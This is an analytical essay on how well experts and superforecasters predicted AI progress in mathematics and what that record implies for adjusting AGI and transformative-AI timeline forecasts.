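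Other results from the same tournament suggest that the experts led because they tended to expect fast progress, rather than because they were better forecasters. Superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, and climate experts were even more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. Climate and AI experts both expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, the gap between the most and least accurate XPT groups was only 0.18 standard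 deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Differences within a group can also matter more than differences between groups. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts by LEAP's experts came from disagreement between the experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### People against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared XPT participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule, although they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

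The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. In mathematics, by contrast, a forecast of no change would have put the 2024 MATH score at 50.3%, about 30 points below the experts' median. It would also have given IMO gold a probability of zero, making its log score on that question infinite.

Extending the trend worked better in mathematics, but forecasters in 2022 could not do this for IMO medals because no AI system had won one. On MATH, a straight-line extrapolation from Minerva's score was about 15 points too high after one year. On FrontierMath, the result depended heavily on whether the line started before or after o3.

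### Testing the explanations

One common explanation for the late forecasts is anchoring, which means that forecasters stay too close to the first number they see. A participant in Steinhardt's contest, commenting on his *AI forecasting two years in*, suspected that Hypermind had pulled uninformed forecasters down by plotting the current scores. The AI Digest survey gives this some support, since the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 seems to have risen by about 17 points when o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. But it is sensible to revise a forecast when the current score changes, and anchoring should make people underestimate progress on every rising benchmark. The same respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, predicting 88% when the result was 80.9%.

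A survey question about AI companies' revenue shows how much a better anchor might help. The survey gave respondents an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for three companies. Epoch AI calculated that if respondents had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have forecast $19.2 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

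Another explanation is that forecasters relied too much on the long history of slow progress. Hadshar quotes an XPT team's summary of its debate about when advanced AI would arrive. Some members projected from very recent models, while others took "the long view" and pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Simon and Newell's overconfidence may have made people in 2022 more cautious. The team was not discussing mathematics, but if its members reasoned the same way about the IMO, that would help explain the low probabilities. The long view does well over short periods, as Metaculus's 1% for a Millennium solution by July 2025 shows, but badly when the pace of progress changes.

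It is easier to check whether the intervals were too narrow. In August 2023, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the XPT superforecasters' 95th percentile, though they had given it only 5% themselves. It gave a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance of exceeding Steinhardt's. Steinhardt thought he had done better because he had practised calibration, and that most novices don't realise how wide a 95% interval has to be. Hypermind's limits on interval width may have mattered on some questions. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in*, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result without those limits. Overconfidence explains why the misses scored so badly, but not why so many were in the same direction, since an interval can be too narrow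 on either side.

Stale forecasts affect some published figures. In 2022 a reader of Steinhardt's results was surprised that Minerva had hardly moved Metaculus's date for IMO gold, and wondered whether too few people were forecasting. Other documents also repeat old forecasts. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gave LEAP's medians from the summer of 2025 as experts' expectations for FrontierMath, including 75% by 2030. Seven months later the best score was 94%.

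Yet up-to-date forecasts were also often too low. Manifold's traders could revise their prices at any time, but about a week before the contest they still gave IMO gold only a 38% chance. Hypermind's 2022 forecasts closed a month after Steinhardt's, when his reasoning was already public, but the MMLU result was still far above their predicted range.

The best explanation for the direction of the errors is that new methods arrived and forecasters did not expect them to keep working. Minerva's training and voting produced the jump on MATH, and reasoning models produced the later jumps. Mathematicians also describe the change as sudden. One writes of a "phase transition" over eight or nine months. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) dates language models' ability to do mathematical research to 2026 and reports that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour,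 with little or no human help.

A new method can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts should improve once people have seen it. Forecasts on MATH did improve, but the AI researchers still gave 2054 for a long-standing problem three months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. Todd's account of his own mistakes may explain why. In early 2025 he could not tell whether progress would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or fall back to the earlier one, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and he had also given too little weight to the possibility that it would speed up again.

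## How much weight to give expert forecasts of transformative AI

Many of the people who expected automating mathematics to take decades have also forecast when transformative AI will arrive. A reader can use their record on mathematics to adjust those forecasts, either by giving more weight to the forecasters who did better or by shifting all the dates to correct for past errors. Reweighting the forecasters changes little, but shifting the dates can move the expected arrival almost twenty years earlier or push it into the next century, depending on which past forecasts the reader uses to estimate the error.

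### Current forecasts

LEAP asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

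Both dates depend on a condition. Panellists first gave the chance that more than half of them would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. They then gave a year on the assumption that this happens. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% turns these into 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall forecast doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines median answers to separate questions.)

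Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by ability, as AGI is here. LEAP's experts also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, they gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the highest. If a change as large as the industrial revolution belongs at level 9 or above, they gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI. Part of the gap may be because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. Some panellists may also think that AI can transform the world before it beats strong professionals in every occupation.

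Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. It also reports that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

### Trusting the better forecasters more

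The standard way to reweight forecasters is to multiply each one's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. For two forecasters with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, who gave the event probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\frac{w_1^{\text{new}}}{w_2^{\text{new}}} = \frac{w_1}{w_2} \times \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

In their bet on whether AI would win IMO gold, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%. AI did reach gold, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that one forecaster gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2040 and another gives it 25%. Their average is 42.5% with equal weights and about 48% if the first forecaster counts double.

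Christiano originally included this rule in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, but moved it to a footnote after a commenter objected that it was far too strong. The commenter would have given Yudkowsky only about 1.05 times Christiano's weight, which makes the average in the example 43%. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a recommendation. He and Yudkowsky had each spent at most a few hours on the question, so the bet was weak evidence about their theories of AI progress. He also thought it revealed little about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, because theorem proving had attracted so little.

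The same rule applies to groups. XPT domain experts gave IMO gold 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If a reader gives LEAP's experts 3.7 times the weight of its superforecasters, the average of their AGI dates moves about a year later, from between 2048 and 2049 to a little after 2049. The average moves later because LEAP's experts now give a slightly later date than its superforecasters, even though XPT's experts earned the extra weight by expecting faster progress.

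Reweighting the forecasts also can't produce a date outside their range, so it can't remove the error when nearly all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, as they were on mathematics.

Sarma and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers relative to superforecasters on AGI. The XPT provides some basis for AI benchmarks, since the experts did better on all four AI questions. The conclusion holds for AGI, because none of the AGI forecasts has come due. However, Sarma and colleagues cite as support Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predicted AI no differently from non-experts, which is unsound because it rested on the misread column that Grace discovered.

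### Correcting the date

The second method multiplies the forecast wait by a horizon ratio from the past:

$$\text{corrected date} = \text{date of forecast} + H \times \text{forecast wait}.$$

In spring 2026, LEAP's experts expected AGI in about 24 years. Of the nine horizon ratios for mathematical forecasts made since 2016, the middle five lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying 24 years by those ratios gives a wait of about 5 to 10 years, while using Simon and Newell's ratio of 3.9 gives about 94 years.

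| Past forecasts taken as a guide | Horizon ratio | Experts' 2050 becomes | Superforecasters' 2047 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics since 2016 | 0.2–0.4 | 2031–2036 | 2030–2034 |
| Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 | 0.67–0.77 | 2042–2045 | 2040–2042 |
| No correction | 1 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | 3.9 | 2120 | 2108 |

The second row uses Cotra's estimate that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

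The formula is simple, so the result depends on which row is chosen. One way to choose is by the kind of forecaster. LEAP's experts resemble the researchers whose forecasts about mathematics were too late, since both groups answered a long list of survey questions. Simon and Newell were describing the promise of their own program to an audience, so they are more like the head of an AI company today. Todd's rule of thumb for such leaders is a ratio between 1 and 3. If it applies to the leaders who expect AGI in one to four years, AGI would arrive in one to twelve years, between 2027 and 2038.

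That range contains the 2031 to 2036 window obtained from the experts, but this is weak confirmation. Todd drew his rule from statements about the next six months, and nobody knows whether it holds over several years. The mathematical ratios also come mostly from events that have already happened, which biases them towards short waits.

Choosing a row by the kind of event forecast gives a different result. AGI requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of these occupations have little in common with solving a stated problem. By that criterion, Cotra's ten tasks are the better guide because they cover five fields, although ten tasks over seven months are very little evidence about a 24-year forecast.

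Both choices assume that forecasters will repeat their old mistakes. If they have already adjusted their views, correcting their forecasts adjusts for the same mistakes twice. LEAP's panel has adjusted a little. LEAP also asked about AI's impact by 2040 in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. In the nine months between the surveys, the expected impact rose by 0.2 of a level among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters.

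Respondents to the LEAP survey could not have adjusted to most of the mathematical results, because it closed nine days before the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, when the Navier–Stokes solution was still four months away. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the disproof to exactly six months before the Riemann announcement. Even in the autumn, after the Navier–Stokes solution, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

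### From mathematics to AI research

Moving the AGI date because of mathematics makes sense only if progress in mathematics is evidence of progress elsewhere. Christiano put a number on this in February 2022, more than three years before the gold medals. He gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040 and wrote that an IMO gold might raise this to 40%. In odds, the change is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.75} = \frac{1}{3} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{0.40}{0.60} = \frac{2}{3},$$

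so the odds double. He therefore thought gold by 2025 was twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it would not. With his 8% for gold overall, the two probabilities are 12.8% and 6.4%.

Christiano also expected to raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden transition to very advanced AI, from 30% to 50%. A gold medal in a neglected field would suggest that progress depends on how much effort people put in, and effort can increase quickly.

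His statement is unusually good evidence about how much the medal should count, because he could not have fitted it to the outcome. He added that he would make a smaller change in the same direction if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. In 2025 AI won gold for the first time and failed on problem 6, so by his rule the odds should have risen by a factor of less than two.

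Later successes should not each count as a separate update. The forecasts that were too late cover eight different outcomes, but the same improvements in language models lie behind most of them. Doubling the odds once for each outcome would take Christiano's 25% to almost 99%, which is absurd. If the outcomes amount to two or three independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, the result is 57% or 73%. Even these figures are probably too high, since nothing shows that a better score on MATH should raise the odds as much as the medal.

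Häggström points out that AI improved greatly over the past year at mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, which all have much in common with the skills needed for AI research. He expects that within months the best systems will be good enough at AI research to start improving themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one. Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI.

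One reply is that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought. Häggström quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts this but worries that if people misjudged the difficulty of the most famous problem in mathematics, they may also be misjudging how hard it is to find much more efficient ways to build AI.

Soares is right that the reply doesn't restore confidence in the old forecasts, since forecasters of transformative AI also have to judge the difficulty of unsolved problems. But they can err in either direction. The fact that people overestimated the difficulty of one problem is a reason to be less certain about how hard the others are, and only a weaker reason to expect them to be easy.

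According to the argument from AI research, an AI that can do AI research may lead to successors that learn the other jobs, so mathematical skill doesn't need to carry over to every job. The argument therefore depends mainly on how much of AI research is testable in Yudkowsky's sense. A researcher can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster. Finding out whether a line of research was worth pursuing takes far longer, and the answer may never be clear.

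Forecasts about programming support Häggström's view. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than expected, though this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

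LEAP's panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The AI Digest survey included a question even closer to AI research, about RE-Bench. This is another METR benchmark, which gives models open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 1.1 and a result of 1.13. The respondents generally expected unusually fast progress, and on this question they were right. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into the score, because the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can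 involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

### Outside mathematics and code

Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Mathematics suits AI partly because developers can train a model on attempts that a program has found correct. No program can check a wedding plan this way, and each real attempt takes months.

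In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra gave a 20% chance that AI would organise a wedding for 100 guests, including the venue, caterers and seating. In August she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI was nowhere near doing so. She had given an 80% chance that AI would organise a child's birthday party, but it was unclear whether this had happened, although every component seemed to exist. Overall, she found that progress was roughly in line with her forecasts in logistics and video, a bit ahead in games and far ahead in mathematics. She did not think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the most extreme developments because earlier milestones had come somewhat sooner than she expected.

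Forecasters have also overestimated progress on some technical measures. Steinhardt's 2021 contest, in which forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH, included a question about adversarial robustness, a model's ability to classify images correctly after someone has altered them to fool it. Progress on that measure was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected.

A larger comparison comes from a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023, and found where each result fell in its forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, results should be spread evenly across the distributions. They were when he took all the questions together, but the pattern changed when he separated the questions by type.

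| Type of question | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Forecasters expected too little |
| Computing power | Forecasters expected too much |
| Number of research papers | Forecasters expected too much |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too much, but possibly by chance |

Prieto's analysis is the best evidence that forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks without underestimating everything else about AI. Prieto acknowledges its weaknesses. One measure of computing power was the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the analysis covers none of the period in which AI companies grew fastest.

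Economic forecasts from that later period were mixed in accuracy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there has been none. But respondents to the AI Digest survey expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the actual figure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. The survey respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

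In these results, AI revenue grew faster than forecast, while the economy as a whole behaved as expected. Transformative AI, unlike AGI, requires a change in the whole economy, and forecasters have not underestimated that kind of change so far. Small effects today are still weak evidence about the 2030s, because an economy can look normal until AI can replace whole jobs.

This contrast is most extreme among bold public predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of them by September. Only the one about IMO gold came true. The other four, about radiologists, programming, AI agents at work and AI smarter than any human, were too early. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate ordinary forecasts are.

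LEAP's definition of AGI makes unevenness especially important, because the last occupation to fall determines the date. Suppose AGI requires success in ten unrelated fields, and each has an even chance of success by a given year. The chance of all ten is

$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Suppose AI has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of ten unrelated fields. If it has already succeeded in one of them, mathematics, the chance that it will succeed in all the other nine is only 0.2%. Real fields are related, and to the extent that one advance brings success in all of them, success in mathematics is much better evidence of success in the others. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about a system that beats people in 80% of fields, which may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

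### Accuracy now and beliefs about later

Forecasters' accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions does not yet help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

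Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the test shows little about people who are good at forecasting AI. Beliefs about risk also differ from beliefs about dates, since someone can expect AGI soon and think it will be safe. The AI Digest survey is more relevant, and it also found little relationship between accuracy and how soon respondents expected human-level AI.

Part of the explanation is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median AGI date in one post was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ largely over whether benchmark scores are a good measure of progress towards AGI. If both predict next year's scores correctly, that will not settle their dispute. This also means that a forecaster like Erdil may not have made the kind of error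 that a horizon ratio from mathematics would correct.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), specialists were more worried about AI than superforecasters were. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much.

Crowd forecasts generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. The analysis also found systematic errors in some high-stakes areas, so a platform's good overall calibration doesn't guarantee that its AGI forecasts are well calibrated.

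The first test of longer-range forecasts will come in 2030. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' will rise by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, it will fall by less than a tenth.

### Rules for reading a forecast

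It helps to check a forecast's definition and conditions before its date, because both can change the date. The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and including the chance that it doesn't moves the date to about 2057. In 2023, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for automating all tasks and automating all occupations, and Adamczewski finds that people have reported the earlier date far more often. The format of a question can matter even more than its content. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events.

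How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on when it was made and what has happened since. LEAP's panel answered before almost all the mathematical results of 2026, and AI nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast for software tasks while the survey was still open.

A median forecast should be given with its range, because a single date doesn't show the disagreement that Murphy and colleagues found among LEAP's experts. The range should also be wider than stated in both directions, because results on MATH fell far above the forecasters' ranges, and Prieto found that when Metaculus was too optimistic, the result usually fell below the 10th percentile.

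Adjust for direction only where the record supports it. For tests with answers a program can check, including programming tests, it is reasonable to expect scores to rise faster than the median forecast. For effects on employment or GDP, there is no such pattern to correct. AGI depends on both kinds of progress, so a reader can mix the corrected and uncorrected forecasts instead of choosing one. The experts' answers imply roughly a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. If the milder mathematical ratio of 0.4 applied, the chance would be about 40%. Someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that the ratio carries over to AGI should say

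$$\frac{1}{3} \times 40\% + \frac{2}{3} \times 15\% \approx 23\%.$$

The one-in-three figure is a judgement, but a reader who writes it down can see how much the answer depends on it.

One successful forecast should not make anyone an authority. Before his bet with Yudkowsky was resolved, Christiano agreed that a win should not double the relative weight given to Yudkowsky's views. A forecaster who has been right on several unrelated questions deserves more weight, but much of the apparent record on mathematics comes from questions that were related.

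Finally, it helps to decide in advance what would change the forecast, as Christiano did. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone relying on a late date for AGI should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. People who expect AGI soon also need a test that could count against them. Cotra's example of organising a wedding would work, because people would pay for the service and the first one would be hard to miss. If AI still can't organise a wedding several years after proving the Riemann hypothesis, its success in mathematics was a poor guide to its other abilities.
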